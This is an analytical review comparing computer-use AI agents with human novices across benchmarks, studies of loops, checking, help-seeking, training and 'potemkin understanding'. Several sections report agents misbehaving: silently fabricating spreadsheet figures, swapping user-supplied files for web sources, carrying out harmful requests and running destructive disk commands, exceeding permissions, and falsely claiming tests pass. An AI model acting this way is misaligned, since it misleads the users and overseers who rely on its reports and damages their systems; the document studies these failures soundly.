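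Of the eight models tested in July 2026, the best scored 0.96 out of 1 at recognising clicks. The best scores were about 0.75 for drags and 0.66 for key commands, and every model identified the exact keys in fewer than half of the cases. Some key commands barely change the screen; saving a file, for instance, may change a single character in the window's title bar.

The best model put the screenshots in the right order 65% of the time, compared with at most 17% for guessing. Some sets included a stray screenshot from another recording. Claude Opus 4.8 spotted 97% of the strays but gave a fully correct answer for only 51% of these sets, so it ordered the two remaining screenshots little better than chance.

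A second person reviewed every puzzle and removed the ambiguous ones, so a careful human should be able to solve the rest, but this is little evidence of how a beginner would do. The puzzles are harder than real work in one respect, because an agent at work has a record of what it just did, but easier in another, because the model's task is to look for a change.

In the Windows study, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that the agent with a mouse took separate steps to check its work more often than sighted people did. But much of a sighted person's checking leaves no record, because she can watch a chart's title change as she types it. They also reported that sighted participants rarely repeated an action to confirm its result, whereas blind participants often did. Like the blind participants, an agent that works from still images has reason to check deliberately.

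Professionals behave in much the same way. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) observed that professionals checked intermediate results more often when a program had produced the work than when they had built it by hand on the screen.

MAP's figures on checking need some caution, because Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues instructed the labelling model not to treat verification, corrections or retries as separate steps. The model will therefore have labelled many checks by both people and agents as part of the surrounding task. The same instruction weakens the paper's claim that agents leave out corrections that people make, because it makes MAP poorly suited to counting corrections.

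The number of checks also matters less than which errors they catch. *OSWorld 2.0* lists skipped verification among the main weaknesses of newer agents on long tasks. This is compatible with MAP's finding, since an agent could look at the screen after every click and still never reopen the finished file.

### Repeating a failed step

For *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) ran two agents on 39 OSWorld tasks, but they analyzed repeated errors only for GTA1. In that agent, OpenAI's o3 plans each step and a much smaller model finds the place to click. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the plan was correct but the agent clicked in the wrong place and kept repeating the step.

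In one task, GTA1 had to make Bing the browser's default search engine. It correctly planned to click the list of search engines and scroll to Bing, but the smaller model kept clicking near the browser's tabs. Between steps 23 and 41, o3 repeatedly noted that the screen still showed the same engines before dropping the plan. That loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. The agent eventually reached its limit of 100 steps, 72 of which were spent in ten loops.

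In GTA1, o3 detected the problem almost at once, but this did not change where the smaller model clicked. A person who kept hitting the tabs would see the pointer in the wrong place and move it.

In failed runs of more than 50 steps, loops took up 66% of the steps. GTA1 recovered from 54% of the loops, abandoned its approach in 37% and ran into the step limit in 9%. Abandoning the approach is often right, so the main problem is how long GTA1 took to do it.

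The 66% figure is probably somewhat too high. Abhyankar and colleagues counted two successive steps as part of a loop if they matched on at least two of four criteria: similar plans, similar actions, clicks within 50 pixels of each other, and nearly identical screenshots. An agent scrolling steadily down a long list would meet the first two. The figure also comes only from long failures, where one would expect to find loops.

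### Counting the extra steps

Two computer science students wrote out a minimal route for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks to judge how many steps each task needs. The routes averaged 2.8 actions in the image editor GIMP and 13.2 in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc. People at work, especially beginners, would deviate from these ideal routes.

Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. An earlier version of their paper put the range at 1.4 to 2.7. The newer range comes from a score that combines success with efficiency:

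score = average of (*r* × *h* / *a*) × (1 − *f* / *S*)

For each task, *h* is the number of steps in the students' route, *a* is the number the agent took, and *r* is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if not. The second bracket penalizes slow failures, where *f* is the average number of steps in failed runs and *S* is the step limit. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored 15.6%, a ratio of 2.7. The figure of 4.3 comes from a stricter version that counts several actions as one step if a person could do them all from the same view of the screen.

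The penalty makes these ratios a poor measure of how long successful runs were. If the failed runs used half the step limit on average, the penalty alone would halve the score, and the successful runs would have been only about a third longer than the students' routes.

The Windows study allows a more direct comparison, because Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues logged the clicks of both people and agents on the same 60 tasks.

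| User | Clicks per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 19.0 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.6 | 20% |

Qwen's figure suggests a lot of fruitless clicking, while Claude clicked about as often as people did. Claude's average could still include a few tasks where it got stuck repeating actions, and its habit of typing long web addresses and commands would also have saved it some clicks.

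When one method failed, both sighted and blind participants tried another, such as switching from a toolbar to the right-click menu or from one shortcut to another. They had used computers for about two decades and knew several ways to do most things. Beginners know fewer, and some learners in Frese's early studies of software training felt trapped.

### Whether newer agents still loop

GTA1 and Agent S2 were leading agents in 2025. No later study appears to have counted loops in the same way, but several suggest that misplaced clicks now cause less of the waste. In *DSAgentBench* (2026), which tests data-science work on a desktop, open-source agents almost always used all their allowed steps, and grounding errors caused 97% to 98% of their failures. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped early on a substantial share of tasks. Models with better grounding, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6,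 also failed because of bad code and reasoning.

*ComponentBench* compares agents' step counts with a human reference for the same task. Working from screenshots alone, GPT-5 mini took 3.6 times as many steps as the reference on average, and at least nine times as many in the worst tenth of cases. When agents received a list of the elements on the screen or a screenshot with numbered marks, they typically needed no more steps than the human. This is consistent with most of the extra steps coming from trouble hitting the target.

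Agents with better aim still take some unnecessary steps. Gemini 3 Flash, using a tool that let it combine up to four actions into one step, passed 95.2% of the tasks but stayed within the human step count on only 56.1%. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, also sometimes took many irrelevant steps in OSWorld-Pro, though not necessarily repeated ones.

### Asking for help

In MAP's data, the agent using a mouse pursued 45 distinct goals, while sighted people pursued 86. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents skip side goals, such as seeking help or closing extra windows.

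The comparison is uneven because the 86 goals come from eight people and 240 traces, while the 45 come from one agent and 30 traces. Eight people will think of more side goals than one agent even if each pursues no more than the agent does. With 45 distinct goals in 30 traces, the agent averaged at least 1.5 goals per trace, compared with about 1.6 for people. The keyboard agent pursued fewer, averaging 1.17.

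Help-seeking came mainly from the blind participants. It accounted for 9 of the 22 side goals the paper counts for them, and 5 of those 9 involved a screen-reader assistant. The sighted participants' side goals were more often about checking results and managing windows. They completed 99% of the tasks and seldom needed help, so an agent that never asks for help differs little from them. The comparison with the blind participants is more informative for the keyboard agent, which completed only 42% of the tasks to their 85% and so had more reason to look something up.

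In principle, the agent could have searched the web for instructions, as the human participants were free to do, because it had a browser on the same kind of machine. Office workers turned to colleagues, manuals and other help for more than 11% of their errors, but the agents had no colleagues to ask. Each search would also have used up some of the agent's 50 or 100 steps for the task.

Agents differ in how readily they consult the user. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Manus asked the user for confirmation or approval 12.5% to 37.5% more often than the other agents did. Manus runs on Claude models, as did one of the other set-ups, so the difference probably comes partly from the program around the model. Similarly, in Computer Agent Arena, only some agents made good use of a command for asking the user. *OSWorld 2.0* still lists guessing instead of asking as a common failing in 2026.

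### Carrying on with a bad request

Sometimes the mistake is in the request, and the right response is to question it. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, wrote 90 tasks of this kind and tried them on nine models. A third of the tasks paired a harmless-looking instruction with a harmful context. In one, the agent had to copy a text file into a comment on somebody's post, and the file contained a death threat. Another third left out something important. In one of these, the agent had to run "the script" that tidied a folder, but there were two scripts, and agents that guessed from the file names often deleted everything. The last third were contradictory or impossible, such as cropping a picture to a negative size.

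On average, the models set out to do the undesirable action in 80.8% of the tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do it least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5%. The two smallest models fully carried it out in only about 20% of tasks, but this seems to reflect a lack of skill rather than caution, because they set out to do it as often as the others.

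Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8% does not estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary work. The researchers also used a language model, o4-mini, to judge the runs, although it agreed with human judges about 94% of the time on a sample of 48. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

The comparison includes only models, so we don't know how people would have done. Novices would surely fall for some of the tasks. One task asked for confidential files to be protected by setting their permissions to 777, a code that gives every user full access. Someone who had never seen the code would probably do as told, which would be an ordinary knowledge error. Noticing the death threat, however, takes no knowledge of computers.

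Agents were also asked to create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, a part of the disk that serves as extra memory. After failing in the graphical program, they tried powerful disk commands in the terminal and sometimes left the machine unable to start. Unlike GTA1, which got stuck in loops, these agents changed their approach, but they should have given up on the goal. A beginner might not realise that the disk was too small either, but probably wouldn't know the commands that did the damage.

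### Reporting the result

An agent that can't finish a task can still say so. Wang and colleagues compared agents with professionals on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired 48 freelancers with relevant education and current experience, three for each task, and let them use any tools, including AI. The four agent set-ups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source program OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

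The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the professionals'. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even design work, so the study is only partly about using a computer through the screen.

In one task, an agent had to enter figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. When it could not extract them, it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the fabrication, even in its own notes. In another task, an agent had trouble reading company reports that the user had supplied as PDFs, so it used reports it found on the web instead. Those reports were public, so the switch may have done little harm, but doing the same with a firm's private accounts would be more serious.

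Wang and colleagues suspect that training encourages such behaviour when it rewards an agent for producing an output without checking the steps the agent took. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The agent was able to read the bills, since it went through them one by one and got the figures right when the researchers gave it a description of how a person had done the task.

These cases support one prediction drawn from Schneier and Sanders, that agents would report a botched task as finished when they could have admitted failure. But the study is from 2025, so it does not show whether newer agents are more honest.

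### People who bluff and click again

One could object that people also press a button that doesn't work five times and put a guess in a report. Usability researchers have long treated repeated actions as a sign of a problem with the interface, and Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues give an example from their traces. Users had to apply a PowerPoint theme called Gallery, but they couldn't choose it directly by name and had to move through a long strip of themes. Most of the traces from both the sighted and the blind group contained unusually many actions at this point.

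When so many people get stuck in the same place, the program is probably at fault. GTA1's loop in the browser settings had a different cause, since the agent had identified the right place to click but could not hit it. The reply is right that repetition alone does not set the agent apart from people, but it would be unusual for anyone with a working mouse and normal sight to get stuck for this reason.

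It is harder to say whether people would bluff as agents do, because the people in these studies had little reason to. The professionals found the bills trivial to read. They also worked through a freelance marketplace where clients rate them, so inventing a figure could have lost them future work. In the Windows study, a researcher watched each session, so a participant who could not find a setting had nothing to gain by pretending to have found it.

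In the studies of checking, help-seeking, clicks and the quality of finished work, people and agents did the same tasks, but the people were not beginners. The findings on loops and bad requests come from tests of agents alone. A trainee afraid of looking incompetent might well hand in made-up figures, but nobody has measured how often that happens on tasks like these.

Even if trainees bluff just as often as agents, their supervisors may catch them more easily. A trainee who invents figures knows it and may admit it if asked directly. Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely mention such departures. One agent made up data for five receipts, but the researchers' summary of its steps described a program for extracting data from the receipts it had just viewed. A supervisor reading that summary would not notice the problem unless she opened the receipts herself.

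## Whether novice-like errors show a gap that training can close

The optimistic argument is that training can correct agents' mistakes because they resemble those of novices. Novices err because they lack knowledge that practice supplies, so on this view agents must also lack knowledge, and training can supply it. An employer who accepts this argument will treat a clumsy agent like a trainee and expect it to stop making these mistakes in time.

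The first premise is only partly true. Agents misclick, leave work unsaved and guess at what the user wanted, but so do office workers with decades of experience. The clearest sign of a novice is not knowing how a program works, and the usual categories of agent failure don't include that.

Judging by Prümper and colleagues' study of clerical workers, the second premise holds only for knowledge errors. Practice will teach a clerk that Wireshark has a separate export command, but it may not stop her from clicking the line below that command by mistake.

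Even if both premises held, the conclusion would not follow, because two users can make the same mistake for different reasons. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol played a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. It took a long time over each move and made little progress, much as a slow pupil might. The cause was largely the test set-up, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record grew long, its oldest moves as well. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without any further training.

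The argument's conclusion can be true even if its reasoning is wrong. Training can make a model better at locating a button in an image without teaching it more about the software, so it may remove some errors that missing knowledge didn't cause.

### Three kinds of learning

A user can learn within one attempt, for example by not reopening a menu that turned out to be the wrong one. A user who remembers earlier attempts can also learn from one attempt to the next. A third kind of learning happens between model versions, when a developer replaces the old model with a newly trained one, and its nearest human equivalent would be replacing the trainee with somebody better taught.

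Novices improve on the job by learning across attempts, whereas agents have improved mainly between versions. The steep rise in OSWorld scores since 2024 came from successive models, which normally began each task with no memory of the previous task. OpenAI reports that on the harder OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.6%, while the simulated time per task fell from roughly 75 minutes to 40.

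If a supervisor tells a trainee that she has filed an invoice in the wrong folder, she will probably file the next one correctly, but an agent without a memory will repeat the mistake unless somebody adds a note to its instructions. A new version of the agent may do better, but its developer chooses what it practises on, and that is unlikely to include a small firm's own booking system.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

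Researchers can test whether an error comes from missing knowledge by supplying the knowledge and seeing whether the error goes away. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tutorial for each of 360 everyday tasks from OSWorld and 169 tasks from ScienceBoard, a benchmark of specialised scientific software. For 110 of the everyday tasks, an experienced Ubuntu Linux user chose an online tutorial and completed the task by following it. For all the other tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash looked at the opening screen, searched the web and wrote a tutorial. Nobody checked the tutorials it wrote.

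The table shows the percentage of everyday tasks that three open models completed, with up to 50 steps per task. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the net share of failures that the tutorials removed.

| Model and tasks | No tutorial | Tutorial | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, everyday | 34.5 | 45.6 | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, everyday | 44.9 | 51.7 | 12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, everyday | 65.7 | 68.2 | 7% |
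| Qwen3-VL-32B, scientific | 14.8 | 36.1 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, scientific | 29.0 | 44.2 | 21% |

The tutorials helped most with scientific software, which the models had probably seen least in training. One would expect this if missing knowledge caused many of the failures. On the everyday tasks, the strongest model gained least. It had less room to improve, but the tutorials also removed a smaller share of its failures.

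Some of the gain may have come from Gemini's planning. It wrote its tutorials for the particular files and menus on the screen, so they were close to plans for the task. The 110 checked tutorials are a cleaner test because people wrote them to explain a feature in general. With those, Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 63.8% to 68.7%.

The agent still failed in 31% of its runs on these tasks, although a person had completed all of them with the same tutorial. Not knowing the procedure can hardly explain most of those failures. But the person knew Ubuntu well, so a beginner might have failed some of the tasks too.

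Nguyen and colleagues then had the model propose three actions at each step, and a second copy of it chose one after seeing the real screens that each would lead to. When the agents already had tutorials, these previews made no significant difference. The researchers used Gemini to sort 2,116 failures from this set-up by cause. The most common cause was failing to tell whether the task was finished, which led some agents to stop too early. The second most common was failing to tell which action would make progress. The second copy often chose an action that had already failed.

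Gemini's labels are rough evidence because automated diagnosis of agents' errors is unreliable. But if the labels are broadly right, many of the remaining failures are what Zapf, Brodbeck and colleagues would call judgement errors, which are not a sign of inexperience.

*Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes a system that lets agents learn from videos, as people often do when they get stuck. It searches YouTube, discards videos that don't show the right program, and cuts the rest into short demonstrations, one of which the agent can consult before each action. This raised success by 2.1 points on OSWorld and 4.2 points on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. The researchers argue that limited knowledge of particular programs is a key reason why agents lag behind people. Such small gains give that claim little support, although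 the videos may not have covered what the agent needed, or the system may have misread them.

### Learning a program by exploring it

Beginners also learn by trying things out, and *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents do so systematically. When a program opens, the agent lists the controls it can see and picks one to try. A checking step then determines whether the action completed a function, opened further options or went wrong. New options go to the top of the list, so the agent explores one menu fully before it turns to the next. To try each option, it restarts the program and replays the clicks that lead there.

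The agent saves each sequence that works as a skill. If a sequence fails, the agent revises and retries it up to a fixed limit, then records the failure if it still doesn't work. It also makes up larger tasks that combine several skills. Finally, a small language model trains on the collected skills until it can write a whole plan at once. This is mostly learning across attempts, with a little extra training.

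The test had 113 tasks, with a limit of 30 steps each. Some were long tasks in GIMP and LibreOffice. Others used interfaces that the agents were unlikely to know. These were Tableau, a program for charting data, and MiniWord, a text editor the researchers built with an unusual layout. The rest needed precise control, such as selecting an exact piece of text or tracing the outline of an object. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by agents using the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, which was also used for the exploration.

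| Tasks | Before exploring | After exploring | After exploring, with prepared routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, GIMP | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Long, LibreOffice | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Unfamiliar, Tableau | 0 | 23 | 25 |
| Unfamiliar, MiniWord | 0 | 30 | 37 |
| Precise, GIMP | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| Precise, LibreOffice | 10 | 10 | 26 |

GPT-5, a much larger model, used Agent S3 without exploring and completed at most 10% of the tasks in any set. Knowing the particular program therefore helped more on these tasks than using a stronger model.

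Exploring helped much less with precise control. In LibreOffice it made no difference until the researchers supplied prepared routines for delicate actions. One routine, for tracing an object in GIMP, calls a separate program to find the outline and clicks a series of points along it. The pattern resembles that of the clerical workers, but the evidence comes from few tasks, an average of 19 in each of the six sets. The people who wrote the routines also designed the test, so they knew which delicate actions it would require.

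The study included no beginners. Its human figures come from experts who had practised the tasks. They averaged 11 to 48 seconds per task, while GPT-5 with Agent S3 took 10 to 21 minutes. After exploring, the small model took 28 to 41 seconds, but these times include failed attempts, and most of the time saved came from giving up early. The agent stopped and reported an error if a task needed a skill it had recorded as a failure.

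Giving up in this way is itself an improvement, since a supervisor might well prefer an agent that stops and says so to one that keeps clicking to no effect or makes up results. A trainee who has failed several times to use a feature also knows to ask someone for help.

### Which errors go first

If agents make errors like a novice's and training removes them, the most novice-like errors should decline first as models improve. To test this, researchers would need to run successive versions of a model on the same tasks and have raters judge how novice-like each failure is, without knowing which version produced it. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

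*DSAgentBench* suggests that misplaced clicks decline before reasoning errors do. But it compared different models at a single point in time, and misplaced clicks are not specific to novices.

A list of the errors that remain after training does not show whether training reduced them. *ComputerRL* (2025) trains an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training favours what succeeds. It sorts the trained agent's errors into misperceived images, trouble coordinating several programs, "operational illusions" and other errors. Any of these could have been more or less common before training.

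OpenAI reports figures for one kind of error in two successive models. It gave each model difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether the model exceeded its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public release, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is not a novice-like error, since a beginner with an impossible task would be more likely to give up or ask for help, yet it disappeared from the test in one generation. OpenAI had designed the test after a real incident. How quickly an error disappears may depend more on how much attention developers give it than on how closely it resembles a human error.

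Whether training can close the gap also depends on how widely the error occurs. *MiRL* (2026) trains agents that work by typing commands in a terminal, targeting specific errors. The researchers found 12,746 error steps across 2,017 practice environments. Eight types of error, each occurring in many environments, accounted for 52.1% of these steps. The most frequent type was false claims about tests. The other errors formed a long tail of mistakes tied to particular environments, such as changing the text "udb" where it was only part of the longer name "udbuf".

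Training an agent not to make false claims about tests could help it in hundreds of environments, but fixing a mistake from the long tail does little to help it with the next program. Mistakes that come from not knowing a particular program's menus presumably belong mostly in that tail. If so, training can close each of these gaps, but there are many of them, and some of the most novice-like errors may be among the last to be fixed.

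### A strange gap that closed

ARC-AGI-3 shows that training can also remove failures that look nothing like a novice's. In each of the benchmark's 135 games, the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. They were novices at these games, though not necessarily at computers. Each game was solved by at least two people.

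Leading models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games in the spring of 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The score reflects how many actions a player needs compared with people, not simply the share of games won. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize examined 160 runs and found that models sometimes mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves on rules from those games. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite its mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered. Experienced computer users also carry habits into the wrong program, but the human testers showed that people could get past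 this and learn the games.

By September the gap had largely closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one adapted to keep the model's reasoning between moves. With the adapted set-up, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who had completed the level. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could win. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with the adapted one.

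The 30-point gap between the set-ups shows how much a model's learning within one attempt depends on what it can keep in memory. But the set-up does not explain the whole improvement. On ARC Prize's standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and less than two months later GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as much.

People who concluded in May that models would never be able to learn unfamiliar games were therefore wrong. The games are far simpler than office software, and the models received them as text rather than images. Even so, the strangeness of the models' failures in these games clearly did not predict how long the failures would last.

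### Tested cases and unfamiliar software

A sceptic could reply that training fixes the cases that benchmarks test without giving a model any general skill. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, called GPT-6 Astra's result impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) considers the key question to be whether the ability is robust, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize also acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the real world's complexity.

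The simplest version of the objection is that the models had memorised the games, which is certainly a concern for the public ones. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that an agent using Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on them after learning from manuals that a GPT-5.6 agent had written. The agent was learning across attempts, using another player's memory, but this is also much like following a published walkthrough. Memorisation is a poor explanation for GPT-6 Astra's scores, because they come from games that ARC Prize does not publish.

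More seriously, a model can practise on many similar games and learn only that kind of game. Some weaker models seem to have puzzle skills this narrow. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The leading models score over 90% on both, so narrow practice is a less likely explanation for their scores, though their developers could have trained them for both.

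The best test for computer use would compare two successive versions of an agent on familiar programs and on programs that could not have been in any model's training data, because they are new or because researchers built them for the test. If the newer version improved about as much on both, its training must have taught it something general, such as where to look for a missing setting or how to check that a file has been saved. If it improved only on the familiar programs, the sceptic would be right that it had learned nothing general. Sorting the errors by type would make the test more informative, because even a competent user can't know a new program's menus in advance but should still notice a wrong click.

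Existing results are mixed. Hu and colleagues' agent handled brand-new terminal programs well, and leading agents do well on OS-Omni's purpose-built websites. But the leading agents score far lower on macOS than on Linux, whereas a person who switched systems would find most things again within days.

MiniWord comes closer to the test described above, because it is a simple text editor in an unfamiliar form. Agents that had not explored it each completed at most 6% of its tasks, even though some of them could use ordinary word processors. Those agents are now old, so the test is worth repeating with GPT-6.2 Astra. It would also need human beginners. The practised experts took longer in MiniWord than in any other program, averaging 48 seconds per task, so its layout may have been awkward for everyone.

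## Whether strange failures show shallow competence

Sceptics argue that agents do not understand the software they use, because they fail in ways that no one who understood it would. On this view, agents succeed by relying on something shallower, such as a familiar arrangement of buttons.

Agents' errors do give sceptics some evidence. In their Windows study, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that agents often completed every step of a task except the last, such as clicking "Save" when exporting a document as a PDF or "Apply" after changing a setting. Beginners forget these steps too, but a person who had found the right menu unaided would almost certainly know what "Save" was for.

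The first premise still needs care, because it is easy to overrate people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence. In the Windows study, even a man with 23 years of computer experience could not find the setting for a slide's orientation.

The argument depends more on the second premise, that understanding rules out strange failures. This premise sounds plausible because one success usually predicts others in people. According to the blog post *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued that machines are different because a machine may do one sophisticated task well without any general competence.

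### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make the sceptics' argument most carefully in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams can test people's understanding with only a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

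To make this precise, let *X* be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that labels each piece of text valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* with this property:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

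A person who answers every question in *S* correctly must therefore have understood the concept. But this inference holds only for interpretations in *F*ₕ. A language model might have an interpretation that no person would hold, one that matches *f*\* on every question in *S* but is wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only facades.

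They conclude that exams made for people are valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. This condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam would also work on a model with very strange misunderstandings if the questions caught them.

To look for these, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. A correct definition served as the keystone. The models then had to recognise examples of the concept, write their own within given constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

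The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. Error rates on the writing tasks ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. On the recognition tasks, the models misjudged about 27% of the examples. The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

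In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme. In a test of how common such contradictions are, nine models wrote examples and later judged them in a separate query. On average, a model contradicted itself in about one case in nine. GPT-4o did so in about one in three, and o3-mini in fewer than one in fifty.

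### How far the result reaches

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that students can and do pass exams without deep understanding by memorising definitions and standard problems. If so, giving a correct definition does not establish understanding even in people.

The objection is a good one, but it defends the models less well than it may seem to. A student who has crammed for an exam has a shallow understanding, even though it is a familiar human kind. We can tell because she can't use the definition she has learned, and the same kind of failure counts against the models. The failure to apply a concept is the evidence of shallow understanding, whether or not any person would fail in the same way.

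Mancoridis and colleagues base their claim that people would not fail like this on examples they think nobody who understood the concept would get wrong. Human scores on the same test would be stronger evidence, since some people who can define Pareto optimality surely struggle to construct an example of it.

The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct uses of the concept as well as a definition, but this made only a modest difference. They then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time, and errs at random, would do this only 35% of the time. This criterion therefore doesn't separate a model that lacks the concept from one that has it and occasionally slips.

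The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The newer models that Graham and colleagues tested mostly kept to one position on questions meant to be unambiguous. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but this result is at least a reason not to assume that today's models contradict themselves as often as GPT-4o did.

None of the models in the potemkin experiment operated a computer, and the argument is harder to apply to agents that do. A model that can define a rhyme but not write one is failing at a task that requires only skill with words. An agent that can explain how to rotate a picture may fail to rotate it because it is bad at dragging the mouse, just as a driving instructor with a broken arm may be unable to drive despite knowing how.

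### Performance and competence

The broken arm illustrates the distinction between competence and performance, which Firestone (2020) borrows from linguistics and developmental psychology in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. A system can have the knowledge a test is meant to measure and still fail because of the test's conditions.

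Babies seem to know that unsupported objects fall. In puppet shows staged by psychologists, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one with something underneath. They still drop their favourite toys, but this seems to reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance about falling.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees brought up among people do not learn to speak, but this might be because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

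Firestone recommends three ways of making comparisons with machines fairer: giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, and adapting the task to each. The second has at least partly explained why image-recognition programs confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo". The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer that a picture showed nothing in particular. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from labels on the same list, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

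Image-recognition networks of the time also had great difficulty learning to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still close to chance after a million. The test conditions do not seem to explain that failure.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. In one of their cases, people had outperformed models on the grammar of sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the prompt included a few examples, models did as well as people or better.

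Millière and Rathkopf also argue that a method need not be shallow just because humans don't use it. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, unlike a model that only looks up memorised sums and so fails on all others. On this view, competence is judged by how far the method extends to new cases.

They count a demand as incidental to a test if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. For computer-use agents, whether a demand is incidental depends on which ability that is. Clicking on a small cell is incidental to understanding spreadsheets, but it is part of using a computer. Employers are usually paying for the ability to use a computer, and if an agent puts an invoice in the wrong folder, the invoice is lost even if the agent knew where it belonged.

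### Giving people an agent's restrictions

One could apply Firestone's second method by putting people under an agent's usual restrictions: still screenshots, clicks by coordinates and a short history. An experienced office worker would look at a single screenshot, with no pointer or animation, type something like "click 412, 638", and wait for the next screenshot.

Memory is harder to restrict because people cannot choose to forget, but a relay would solve this. After every few steps, a new person would take over with only the last three screenshots and any notes the previous person left. The same people would also do some tasks normally, and a group of beginners would work under both sets of conditions.

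If experienced workers limited to still screenshots began to submit payments twice or type whole paragraphs into inactive fields, those errors would be poor evidence that an agent does not understand the software. Errors that agents made and these workers did not would be better evidence. Invented figures in a spreadsheet might well be among them, since working from screenshots seems unlikely to make an honest accountant invent data. People have had no practice at reading coordinates off a picture, so a fair comparison would require giving them some training before the test or a grid over the screen.

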